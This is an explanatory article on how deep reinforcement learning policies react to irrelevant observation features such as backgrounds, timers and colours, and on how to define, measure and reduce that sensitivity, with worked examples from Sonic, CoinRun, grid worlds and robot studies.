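# Policy robustness to irrelevant observation features in deep reinforcement learning: how to define, measure and train for it

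## What it means for a policy to react to irrelevant features

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, often directly from camera images or the pixels of a video game. A well-known weakness of these networks is that a new background colour or wall texture can change their actions even though the task is the same. Policy robustness to irrelevant observation features is the degree to which the actions stay the same when such features change.

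Current systems still have this weakness. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental factors that robot policies may rely on because they coincided with successful actions in the training data.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, probabilities for the next state, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An MDP has the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. This makes the state "a sufficient summary of the past" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*,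 2026).

A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The discount makes early rewards count for more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

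The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. If the expected return is 5 for going left and 3 for going right, and the policy picks each half the time, the state's value is 4 and the advantages are +1 for left and −1 for right.

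### One situation, many renderings

In the MDP above, the agent observes the state itself, but an agent that plays from pixels observes a picture of it. *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the underlying state s, which determines rewards and what happens next, from a rendering function f that maps s to an observation f(s). Changing f does not change the rewards or dynamics. The paper compares renderings to different painters' pictures of one scene. It assumes that f never maps two different states to the same observation, which is one of several conditions that a family of renderings has to meet.

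A policy π that acts on pictures behaves, under a fixed rendering, like some policy that acts on underlying states. This is the induced policy:

μ_f(a|s) = π(a|f(s))

With the same network weights, a second rendering g induces a second policy, μ_g. If μ_f and μ_g differ in some state, the network is reacting to something other than the state. A part of the picture that affects neither reward nor the task-relevant dynamics is a distractor, and an ideal policy ignores it. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) writes this requirement as P(a|u, v) = P(a|u). Here u might be the shape and position of an object the robot must pick up, and v a background texture that always accompanied the object in training.

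Training normally covers only some renderings. Zero-shot transfer means running the trained policy in a new rendering without further training. The generalisation gap is the average return in the training renderings minus the average return over all renderings.

### Two measures of difference between action distributions

One measure of how far apart μ_f and μ_g are in a given state is the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Suppose a policy chooses left, right and jump with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one rendering of the state, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in another. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so TV is 0.3. TV is also the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions, which is reached here by the event "left". It ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical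 to 1 when no action has positive probability under both.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over the actions. Take P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Exchanging P and Q gives 0.51, so KL is not symmetric. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite when an action has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small TV. In this example, TV is 0.4 and the bound is 0.43.

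### Coins on coloured backgrounds

Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy game in which the agent earns a reward by picking up a coin. In the training data, the coin is to the agent's right whenever the background is red and to its left whenever the background is cyan. The colour does not affect the reward, but it perfectly predicts the rewarded action. They argue that a policy trained on such data is likely to learn "go right on red, go left on cyan".

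In this example, which uses invented numbers, each episode consists of one decision, and moving towards the coin earns a reward of 1. Three policies all move towards the coin with probability 0.95 under the training pairing. The first responds only to the coin, the second only to the colour, and the third to both. When the colour is the one paired in training with a coin on the opposite side, the third policy moves towards the coin with probability 0.60. The pairing is then reversed, so that coins on the right appear on cyan and coins on the left on red.

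| Policy responds to | Return, training pairing | Return, reversed pairing | TV between induced policies | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and colour | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Colour only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The last column treats the two pairings as equally likely. Under the reversed pairing, with the coin on the right, the colour-only policy has a value of 0.05, and moving right has an advantage of 0.95. The training return did not show that the policy would miss this better action. TV distinguishes the three policies if it is evaluated across both pairings. R is the largest value of TV over all states and pairs of renderings.

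*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) tested a physical version of this set-up by training a policy for a robot arm on two sets of demonstrations. Each set paired one object, a banana or a watermelon, with one camera position and with the presence or absence of a yellow tablecloth. The study then broke the pairing, for instance by placing the banana in the watermelon's scene, and tested over ten trials per condition whether the arm still followed the corresponding language instruction. Collecting more demonstrations with the old pairing would not have helped such a policy. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes the general point that more data reduces the problem "only when it introduces the relevant variation".

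### The timer in Sonic

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, where they studied agents that play the video game Sonic the Hedgehog from pixels. The agents trained on 47 levels, with reward for moving forward, until they reached a reward of about 5,000, and then played 11 unseen levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and background textures.

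Saliency maps alone are weak evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review by Atrey and colleagues in which only 7% of interpretability claims had experimental support. Song and colleagues tested the scoreboard's effect experimentally. They first trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000. They then trained agents on the normal image with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. The mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network, which has residual connections. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains were roughly two and three times that.

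The scoreboard experiment shows that agents can earn a high training reward from the timer alone, and the blackout experiment shows that access to it did some harm. Much of the shortfall on new levels had other causes, though, because agents still scored only about a quarter of their training reward there when the scoreboard was hidden. Those levels also had new layouts, so the remaining shortfall reflects both their unfamiliarity and reactions to irrelevant features.

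A clock can predict the right action because the game is largely deterministic, so an agent that plays a level the same way every time reaches the same ledge at the same timer reading. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls the general mechanism policy confounding. An agent's own policy restricts which states it visits, and variables that would be useless elsewhere become predictive along those habitual paths. Background scenery is another such cue in a side-scrolling game, because it slides backwards as the character advances.

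More recent agents show the same kind of failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested several algorithms on 17 Atari games with one to four modifications each, such as new object colours or simpler gameplay. Every agent's score dropped significantly across the set of modifications, though IMPALA's average stayed above the human level. In an online study with 128 participants, people coped far better with such changes. In Pong, agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which normally tracks the ball. Saliency maps had suggested a sound strategy because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, and the shortcut became apparent only when the opponent's movement was altered. However, changing the opponent's behaviour changes the game itself, so only some of these results concern how the game is rendered.

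### Why training reward cannot choose between policies

Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for an agent that overfits to its observations even though the underlying dynamics stay the same. To isolate this from other effects, such as those of new layouts, they fixed one MDP and varied only the rendering. Their simplest case is the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the next state is a linear function of state and action, and the cost, or negative reward, is quadratic.

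Let the state s be a list of numbers, and let the best action be a = Ps for some matrix P. The agent receives a longer list made of two blocks. The block W_c s is the same in every rendering; the block W_θ s changes with the rendering θ and is the distractor. Both matrices have orthonormal columns, which means that W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ equal the identity matrix, and that either block alone is enough to recover the state. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the whole observation. For any number α, consider

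K_α = [α P W_cᵀ, (1 − α) P W_θᵀ].

In the training rendering this policy produces the action αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps, which does not depend on α. Every member of the family acts optimally and earns the same return, so no amount of training data from that rendering can distinguish them. In a new rendering θ′ the action becomes αPs + (1 − α) P W_θᵀW_θ′ s. The product W_θᵀW_θ′ is generally not the identity, so the second term makes the action wrong. Only the policy with α = 1 ignores the distractor and works in every rendering.

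In a minimal example, the state is a single number s, the next state is s + a and the cost is ½(s + a)². The agent observes the pair (s, θs), where θ is +1 in training and −1 in the new rendering, and acts by a = −(k_1 s + k_2 θs). In training, any weights with k_1 + k_2 = 1 give zero cost. In the new rendering, the weights (1, 0) still give zero cost, the weights (½, ½) produce no action and a cost of s²/2, and the weights (0, 1) push the state in the wrong direction, giving a cost of 2s². Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps that lower the training cost, reaches (½, ½) if it starts from zero, because the two inputs are identical in training and their weights grow equally.

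*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) notes that many policies may fit the observed data, but few may capture the true mechanism. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) reports an example in which an agent had to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. The agent solved all 6 training tasks but only 36 of 1,265 test tasks (2.8%). It could have solved the training tasks either by learning the distance at which to jump or by recognising each task and memorising a screen position for it. The tasks differed in more than their rendering, because the obstacle moved, but the same ambiguity arises when only the rendering differs.

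### What made the gap larger or smaller

Adding training renderings narrows the choice. Song and colleagues worked out the one-step version exactly, for a state of n numbers, a distractor block of p numbers and m training renderings that are orthogonal to one another. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent gives the reliable block a weight of m/(m + 1), where 1 would be ideal. Their formula for the expected cost in a random rendering then simplifies to

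n/(2(m + 1)²) × (1 + nm/p).

With n = 10 and p = 1,000, this is about 1.26 for one training rendering and 0.045 for ten; a policy that never acts has a loss of 5. Random starting weights increase the loss, because gradient descent doesn't change any component of the weights that has no effect on the policy's actions in training. If the starting weights have standard deviation ψ, this unchanged component adds about 75ψ² with one rendering and still 50ψ² with ten, although the training loss is zero in both cases.

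In the full multi-step problem, the measured gap grew roughly with the square root of the distractor block's dimension, although the one-step formula does not predict a steadily growing gap. Song and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds worse solutions in the multi-step problem because its cost surface is more complicated.

Overparameterisation, the use of more weights than the task needs, instead shrank the gap. Song and colleagues replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices, and in other runs widened a two-layer version. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so neither change let the policy represent anything new, yet the resulting K was also smaller. Song and colleagues attribute these effects to implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others without a penalty term. An explicit penalty on the weights applied to the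 distractor would also have worked, but only because the distractor's position is known in this artificial set-up.

The pattern partly carried over to neural networks. On simulated control tasks with the same two-block observations, wider or deeper networks often generalised better, but the effect depended on the task and the type of nonlinearity. For image-like observations, Song and colleagues found that NatureCNN generalised worst, IMPALA better and a larger IMPALA best, the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The three also differed in how well they could memorise. When shown only the distractor half of the image in a linear-quadratic task, NatureCNN could learn 30 renderings but not 50, IMPALA could learn 2 but not 5, and the larger IMPALA, which had the most parameters, could not learn even 2.

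In CoinRun, the training score is a poor guide to performance on the full distribution of levels. Of sixteen network architectures trained on 100 levels, thirteen reached a training reward of 10.0, to the nearest half point, but the rewards of those thirteen on the full distribution ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Not all of that spread reflects distractors, because CoinRun levels differ in layout as well as appearance. Song and colleagues also tried to predict the gap between training and full-distribution reward from the size of the trained network's weights and the confidence of its action choices, which researchers use for this purpose in image classification, but neither measure was reliable.

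## Deciding which changes in the observation are irrelevant

R depends on which family of renderings it covers. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the leaves on roadside trees, which a self-driving car can ignore, with traffic lights, which it cannot. A low R is good if the renderings only recolour the leaves, but it is a fault if they also swap red and green lights, because it means the policy ignores the colour of the lights. Someone therefore has to use knowledge of the task to decide which changes are irrelevant before computing R.

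### One problem with one-to-one renderings

In the model of Xie and colleagues, each rendering f is one-to-one, so an inverse f⁻¹ recovers the state from the picture. Rewards, dynamics and starting probabilities in the rendered problem follow from those of the one underlying problem that all renderings share:

r_f(o, a) = r(f⁻¹(o), a)

P_f(o′|o, a) = P(f⁻¹(o′)|f⁻¹(o), a)

ρ_f(o) = ρ(f⁻¹(o))

The renderings come from a probability distribution over the whole family, and those used in training keep their relative probabilities.

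These assumptions exclude a wet floor that looks darker and makes a robot slip, because the dynamics change along with the appearance. They also exclude new level layouts. They do allow two renderings to have nothing visible in common.

Song and colleagues use a more specific model, in which the observation has an invariant part and a varying part:

o = h(c(s), g_θ(s))

Here c(s) is the same in every rendering and might show the avatar, monsters and items, while g_θ(s) changes with the rendering θ and might show the background and textures. The function h combines the two, for instance by concatenating them, as in the linear-quadratic example. A policy can ignore g_θ(s) without performing worse if c(s) identifies the state and can be recovered from the combined observation. A yellow background would violate the second condition by hiding a yellow coin.

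### Why one-to-one renderings are not enough

Suppose a task has two equally likely states, s_1 and s_2, and each episode is a single decision. The agent earns 1 for going left in s_1 or right in s_2, and 0 otherwise. It sees only a coloured screen. Rendering f shows s_1 as red and s_2 as blue, and rendering g shows s_1 as blue and s_2 as red. Each rendering is one-to-one, and both show the same underlying problem, so Xie and colleagues' assumptions hold.

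A memoryless policy, which acts on the current picture alone, has only two numbers to choose: the probability x of going left on red and the probability y of going left on blue. Its average returns are

under f: ½x + ½(1 − y)

under g: ½y + ½(1 − x)

The returns under f and g sum to 1 for any x and y, so every memoryless policy averages exactly one half when the two renderings have equal weight. Training on f alone gives x = 1 and y = 0, with a return of 1 under f and 0 under g.

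Invariance does not help here. In both states, the total variation distance between the induced policies is |x − y|, so R = 0 requires x = y. A policy that satisfies this has a return of one half under each rendering. Compared with the policy trained on f, it closes the generalisation gap by losing half of the training return, and its average return across the renderings is no higher.

The coin game with coloured backgrounds is different because the coin stays visible. A coin on the right looks different from a coin on the left whatever the background colour, so one policy can act correctly in all four combinations of coin position and background colour.

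### The block condition

The condition that excludes the colour swap comes from work on block MDPs. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) defines a block MDP as a problem with a finite set of hidden states, each of which produces observations at random from its own set, or block. The blocks do not overlap, so a perfect decoding function maps each observation to the only state that could have produced it. The observation then has the Markov property too. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), by contrast, one observation may fit several states. Du and colleagues concede that the block assumption "appears severe", but note that efficient learning needs it if the reward may depend arbitrarily on the hidden state.

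*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the condition to a family of environments that share states and dynamics but produce observations differently. If state s in one environment and state s′ in another can produce the same observation, then s and s′ must be the same state. The colour swap breaks this rule, because red comes from s_1 under f and from s_2 under g. When the rule holds, the environments' decoding functions agree on any observations they share, so they combine into one function for the whole family.

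Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the error when the rule fails. The mean absolute error of a value estimate based on the observation is at least the smallest difference between unequal state values, multiplied by the probability of decoding the wrong state. In the colour swap, a policy over states that always goes left has value 1 in s_1 and 0 in s_2. Given only red, an estimator assigns a value v between 0 and 1, and its mean absolute error is ½(1 − v) + ½v = ½.

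The rule is stricter than necessary, because a memoryless policy can still act well in two states that share an observation if they also share a best action. Satisfying the rule also does not make the task learnable. Suppose training shows s_1 and s_2 as red and blue, and the test shows them as green and yellow. No colour is ambiguous and a perfect policy exists, but an agent cannot learn from the training data whether green means left or right. Zhang and colleagues note that environments with no observations in common can make the problem arbitrarily difficult. They concentrate on structured overlaps, such as an observation that lists the state variables followed by noise.

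Memory can help even when the rule fails. Consider a version of the colour-swap task with ten decisions per episode, where the state is redrawn at random for each decision, the rendering stays fixed throughout the episode, and the agent sees a reward after each decision. An agent with memory can guess once, infer the rendering from the reward, and get the other nine decisions right. Its expected total reward is 9.5, against 5 for any memoryless policy. The agent must detect the rendering and respond to it, so its behaviour is not invariant to the rendering.

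Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained under few conditions is uncertain which problem it faces under new conditions, and that this uncertainty turns even a fully observed MDP into a partially observed one.

### Distractors that change by themselves

A fixed rendering function cannot describe ducks swimming across the background. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced the exogenous block MDP for such cases. Their example is an agent walking beside a pond. Its position is the endogenous state s, which its actions affect. The ducks, the ripples and the changing sunlight form the exogenous state ξ, which evolves independently of both s and the actions:

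P(s′, ξ′|s, ξ, a) = P(s′|s, a) P(ξ′|ξ)

The two parts also start independently of each other, and every observation reveals both.

If the reward depends only on s, some optimal policy ignores ξ. The proof works backwards through the episode. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters, and it depends only on s. One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, s′. Neither the value of s′ nor its probability depends on ξ. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

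The condition on the reward is needed because the general definition allows ξ to affect the reward. In the inventory problems of *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), customer demand is exogenous because the shop cannot influence it, but a good order still depends on it. Papers use the term differently. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) defines the reward on the whole observation, so the exogenous part can matter, whereas *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) assumes that this part is irrelevant for control. A feature described as exogenous is therefore not necessarily a distractor. Some distractors are also not exogenous, such as the clouds in Sonic, which shift on the screen because the character moves.

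The models also differ in whether the distractor carries information about the state. In Song and colleagues' model it can, because g_θ(s) is a function of s. In an exogenous block MDP, s and ξ stay independent as long as the policy ignores ξ, but Efroni and colleagues give a two-bit example in which a policy that reacts to ξ makes them dependent. The endogenous bit starts at 1, and action 1 switches it to 0. The exogenous bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. If the policy takes action 1 exactly when the exogenous bit is 1, then after one step the two bits always differ, so the distractor predicts the state perfectly.

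| Model | What produces the observation | Does it exclude the colour swap? |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one renderings (Xie and colleagues) | State s, through a fixed function f | No |
| Invariant and varying parts (Song and colleagues) | c(s) and g_θ(s), combined by h | Only if c(s) identifies the state and stays readable |
| Block MDP family (Zhang and colleagues) | State s and noise, through a function for each environment | Yes, by the rule on shared observations |
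| Exogenous block MDP (Efroni and colleagues) | Endogenous state s and exogenous state ξ | Yes, if ξ includes the choice of rendering |

### An exact test and some hard cases

Bisimulation gives an exact criterion for irrelevance. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a robot washing dishes, where new wallpaper changes neither the rewards nor what happens next. The condition on transitions matters because a feature can affect later rewards without affecting the current one. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, but predicting the return also requires the velocities of the cart and pole.

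Occlusion breaks the one-to-one assumption because, if a pillar hides the coin, a coin on the left and a coin on the right can produce the same picture. Freed and colleagues handle this by applying the definition of bisimulation to histories of observations and actions instead of single states. A policy with memory can then tell the two cases apart if it saw the coin earlier. A new background that stays behind the objects doesn't cause this problem, but a new foreground object may hide something the agent needs.

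Low resolution can have the same effect. Many agents shrink images or convert them to grey before the network receives them, so states must remain distinguishable after this processing. For example, a red coin and its green background may become the same grey. The policy then loses information about the coin, so a change in its behaviour is not evidence that it relies on the background.

With a video background, the same state looks different from one moment to the next. It is better to keep the video frame ξ outside the state and include one rendering f_ξ in the family for each possible frame, so that R measures reactions to the video. Counting the frame as part of the state would restore the one-to-one property, but R would not measure those reactions, because it compares renderings of the same state and every comparison would hold the frame fixed. Xie and colleagues' model keeps one rendering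 for a whole episode, so their results on return do not directly apply to a background that changes between steps.

Separating out the distractor also keeps the state space small. Efroni and colleagues used a grid world with five ellipses drawn over the picture, whose positions and sizes changed at every step regardless of the agent's actions. On a 7 × 7 grid, the agent's position and direction give at most 196 endogenous states, far fewer than the possible arrangements of ellipses.

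Moving the camera is an irrelevant change only if the new view still shows everything the agent needs and the actions keep their meaning. "Turn the elbow joint by five degrees" has the same effect from any angle, but the effect of "move towards the left edge of the image" depends on where the camera is. A change can satisfy the definition of irrelevance and still be hard for a network to ignore. Zhang and colleagues treated camera angle as a rendering change in a simulated running task, where networks learned to predict an expert's actions from two angles and were then tested on a third. Error in the new view grew during training even with their method, though more slowly than with the single-task and multi-task baselines.

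Whether colour is relevant depends on the object. The colour of a wall is usually a distractor, while the colour of a signal may specify the goal. Randomly changing the hue of the whole image alters both. If the signal is the only clue to the goal and the new hue turns green into purple, the change has the same effect as the earlier colour swap.

### Features that predict only on the agent's usual path

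A feature can be irrelevant by every test above and still predict the right action in the training data. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The correct motion, horizontal or vertical, depended on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background accompanied the horizontal motion. When tested with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and that book fell. The experimenters then used CUPID, a method for selecting training data, to find and filter out the demonstrations that caused the failures, and the robot's success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

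In that case, the correlation was already present in the demonstrations. A reinforcement learning agent can also produce one itself, through policy confounding, which *Bad Habits* defines as follows. Let Φ(s) be the subset of observation variables that the agent uses. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

where R^π is here the reward and not the robustness measure R, or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next Φ. The left side covers only those states with the given Φ(s) that the policy visits. The operator do(·) sets the variables by intervention, so the right side covers every state that shares those values, visited or not.

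The paper's main example is a maze called Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the other goal and −0.1 for each step. A trained agent might always take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. It can then forget the colour and infer it from its location. The test version adds ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other, so that its location indicates the wrong colour.

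Two further grid worlds have the same structure. In Key2Door, an agent that always collects a key before walking down a corridor can infer from its location that it has the key. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the usual route never enters the bottom row, so the agent can ignore the part of its observation that shows which row it is in, until a roadblock forces it into the bottom row.

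*Bad Habits* compared two standard algorithms over ten random seeds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the current policy's experience. In all three environments, its return in the test version rose and then fell as the agent settled on a route. Deep Q-network (DQN), which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, performed optimally in both versions. This depended on the size of its memory. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN's test performance declined when it kept only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000. Keeping 10% random exploration fixed this, and replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented PPO's decline in the same maze, but random noise was not enough in Key2Door.

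In these examples, the agent drops a variable that it needs elsewhere. Conversely, *Bad Habits* proves that a variable that is superfluous in the full problem can become part of the smallest sufficient description on the policy's own path, as the timer in Sonic does.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) links the problem to how the algorithm weights its experience. In a version of Key2Door that shows whether the agent has the key, an agent at location 6, just before the door, has the key 83.2% of the time if it moves at random and 99.9% of the time if it picks the best action with probability 0.9. Under either policy, moving right at that location has an action value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Advantages relative to the average value at the location, ignoring the key, are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it under the random policy, and 0.006 and −0.994 under the better policy. Weighting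 by advantages therefore gives the rare, informative case much more weight, whereas weighting by action values reinforces moving right in the common case and gives the rare failure no weight.

In the test versions of all three grid worlds, PPO did well when trained on advantages and poorly when trained on action values. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages within each training batch, which removes this benefit. Suau suggests that this explains PPO's failures in *Bad Habits*. Larger batches helped the agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in Frozen T-Maze. Both studies used the same small environments, designed to expose the problem, so the size of the effect in image-based tasks remains an open question.

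Suau also flipped the remembered signal in Frozen T-Maze and measured the KL divergence between the resulting action distributions. After 100,000 training steps, the agent trained on action values barely reacted to the flip except at the start, while the agent trained on advantages reacted throughout the maze. A large divergence was better here because the signal is relevant, but it would be worse if the flipped feature were irrelevant, such as a wall colour.

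### A checklist for accepting a change as irrelevant

1. **Write down the task first.** List the facts that determine rewards and what happens next, and fix the reward function. A feature that is irrelevant for one goal may matter for another.

2. **Compare consequences.** For each state and action, check that the change leaves the reward, the next-state probabilities and the meaning of the action unchanged. Include delayed effects, such as those of velocity in CartPole.

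3. **Look at what the network receives.** After cropping, shrinking and colour conversion, states that need different actions must still be distinguishable, either in the current picture or with the memory that the policy has.

4. **Pool all the renderings.** Search for an observation that comes from one state in one rendering and from another state elsewhere. If the two states need different actions, remove one of the renderings or give the agent memory and evidence about which rendering it faces.

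5. **Separate features that move by themselves.** Keep a video frame or a passing duck outside the underlying state, but check that it does not affect rewards or the endogenous state. Demand in an inventory problem fails this check.

6. **Change the feature by hand.** Correlations in recorded data cannot settle whether a feature matters. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), standard agents relied on a variable that correlated with reward without causing it, and their performance suffered when the experimenters set it independently.

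7. **Leave the usual path.** Repeat the checks on states that the trained policy rarely visits, using random actions or unusual starting positions. On its normal route, the Diversion agent would make the row look irrelevant.

8. **Train one policy on all the renderings together, if they are available.** If it matches the return of policies trained on each rendering separately, the renderings are compatible. A shortfall may mean that they conflict, as in the colour swap, but it may also come from a network that is too small or from insufficient training.

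## Defining invariance as a worst-case divergence

After choosing a family of renderings F, a user can summarise a policy's reaction to them in one number. Xie and colleagues call a policy π R-robust if

R = sup D_TV(μ_f(·|s), μ_g(·|s)), over all states s and all renderings f and g in F.

This is the R of the earlier sections, written as a supremum, or least upper bound. The supremum equals the maximum when there are finitely many states and renderings, but an infinite family may have no maximum. For example, if TV rises toward 0.4 as the background gets brighter but never reaches it, R is still 0.4. Despite the name, a higher R means a less robust policy.

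### Which pairs, which states and why TV

Consider a policy with two actions, left and right. The table gives its probability of going left in two states under two renderings.

| State | Rendering f | Rendering g | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| s_2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With two actions, TV is the absolute difference between the probabilities of going left, so R is 0.4. The much larger difference between s_1 and s_2 under f does not count towards R, because it is the policy's response to the state, and the policy must respond to the state to act well.

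The pairs include renderings that never appeared in training. Suppose the agent trained only on f, and a third rendering h gives probabilities of 0.95 in s_1 and 0.10 in s_2. TV between f and h is at most 0.10, but between g and h it is 0.25 in s_1 and 0.50 in s_2, so R rises to 0.5. Comparing each rendering only with f would have given 0.4. Because TV satisfies the triangle inequality, the largest distance from a fixed reference rendering lies between R/2 and R. Adding renderings can raise R but not lower it, and a rendering that occurs once in a million episodes counts as much as a common one.

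The states include ones the policy never visits. This is useful because a new rendering may push the agent off its usual path, as the ice did in Frozen T-Maze. It also means one odd reaction in a state no policy can reach may determine R.

TV suits this purpose because it is bounded and because it is a metric (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018, *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*). KL divergence is neither. If the TV between the action distributions for two renderings is 0.4, one can draw an action for each rendering so that the two actions agree 60% of the time, but no more often. At that TV, if the values of the available actions differ by at most 10, swapping one distribution for the other changes the expected action value by at most 4.

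Xie and colleagues chose this definition to show how invariance contributes to generalisation, rather than to obtain the tightest possible bound. Other papers have made different choices.

### Dividing by the distance between observations

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, divide TV by the distance between the two observations before taking the supremum:

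K = sup D_TV(π(·|f(s)), π(·|g(s))) / |f(s) − g(s)|

K is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the action distribution can change per unit of change in the picture. A high K means that a small change in the picture can cause a large change in the action distribution. R is at most K times the largest distance between two renderings of the same state, so a small K guarantees a small R only if the renderings are close together.

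K and R can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy has a TV of 0.05 between two pictures that are 0.01 apart, and another has a TV of 1 between two pictures that are 10 apart. The first policy has a K of 5 and an R of 0.05, and the second has a K of 0.1 and an R of 1. By K, the second policy looks far more robust, although its actions change completely between the two pictures.

K also depends on how the distance between images is measured. In a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, raising every pixel by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 6.4, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of only 1. K therefore understates reactions to background changes, which alter many pixels. Rescaling brightness to run from 0 to 255 divides K by 255 but leaves R unchanged.

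If the background colour varies continuously and the policy switches abruptly from one action to another at some shade, K is infinite. An infinite K correctly indicates a threshold, but K is infinite whether the switch changes TV by 0.01 or by 1.

### Averaging over visited states

Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*, studied agents that receive a goal, such as a picture of the desired arrangement, with each observation. Their definition of an invariant policy matches R = 0 with the goal held fixed, but for policies that are not invariant, they average TV over visited observations. They also compare the learned policy with an optimal invariant policy rather than comparing its outputs on two renderings.

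Comparing the learned policy with an optimal policy exposes mistakes that are the same in every rendering, such as always going right, but the optimal policy is usually unknown. If the learned policy is within a TV distance of δ of some invariant policy in every state and rendering, then R ≤ 2δ by the triangle inequality. An average distance of δ does not guarantee this bound.

Averaging can hide a rare but decisive reaction. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a single junction, where a new background makes the policy turn the wrong way. If the background changes the policy's behavior at no other step of the original route, the average divergence over that route is 0.01. The worst-case divergence R is 1, and the agent misses its goal. The average is the better description in other cases, for instance when a large reaction occurs only in a state that rarely arises and has little effect on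 the return.

Some work combines the two approaches by taking the worst case over changes to the observation and then averaging over states. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses such a measure because worst-case bounds "can be overly pessimistic". *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses it because existing training methods compute their penalties as averages over states.

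In the example with renderings f, g and h, suppose the policy spends 90% of its time in s_1. The largest TV is 0.25 in s_1 and 0.50 in s_2, so the combined measure is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.275. Averaging over the three pairs of renderings as well, instead of taking the largest TV, gives 0.183. The same policy therefore has a divergence of 0.5, 0.275 or 0.183, depending on the definition.

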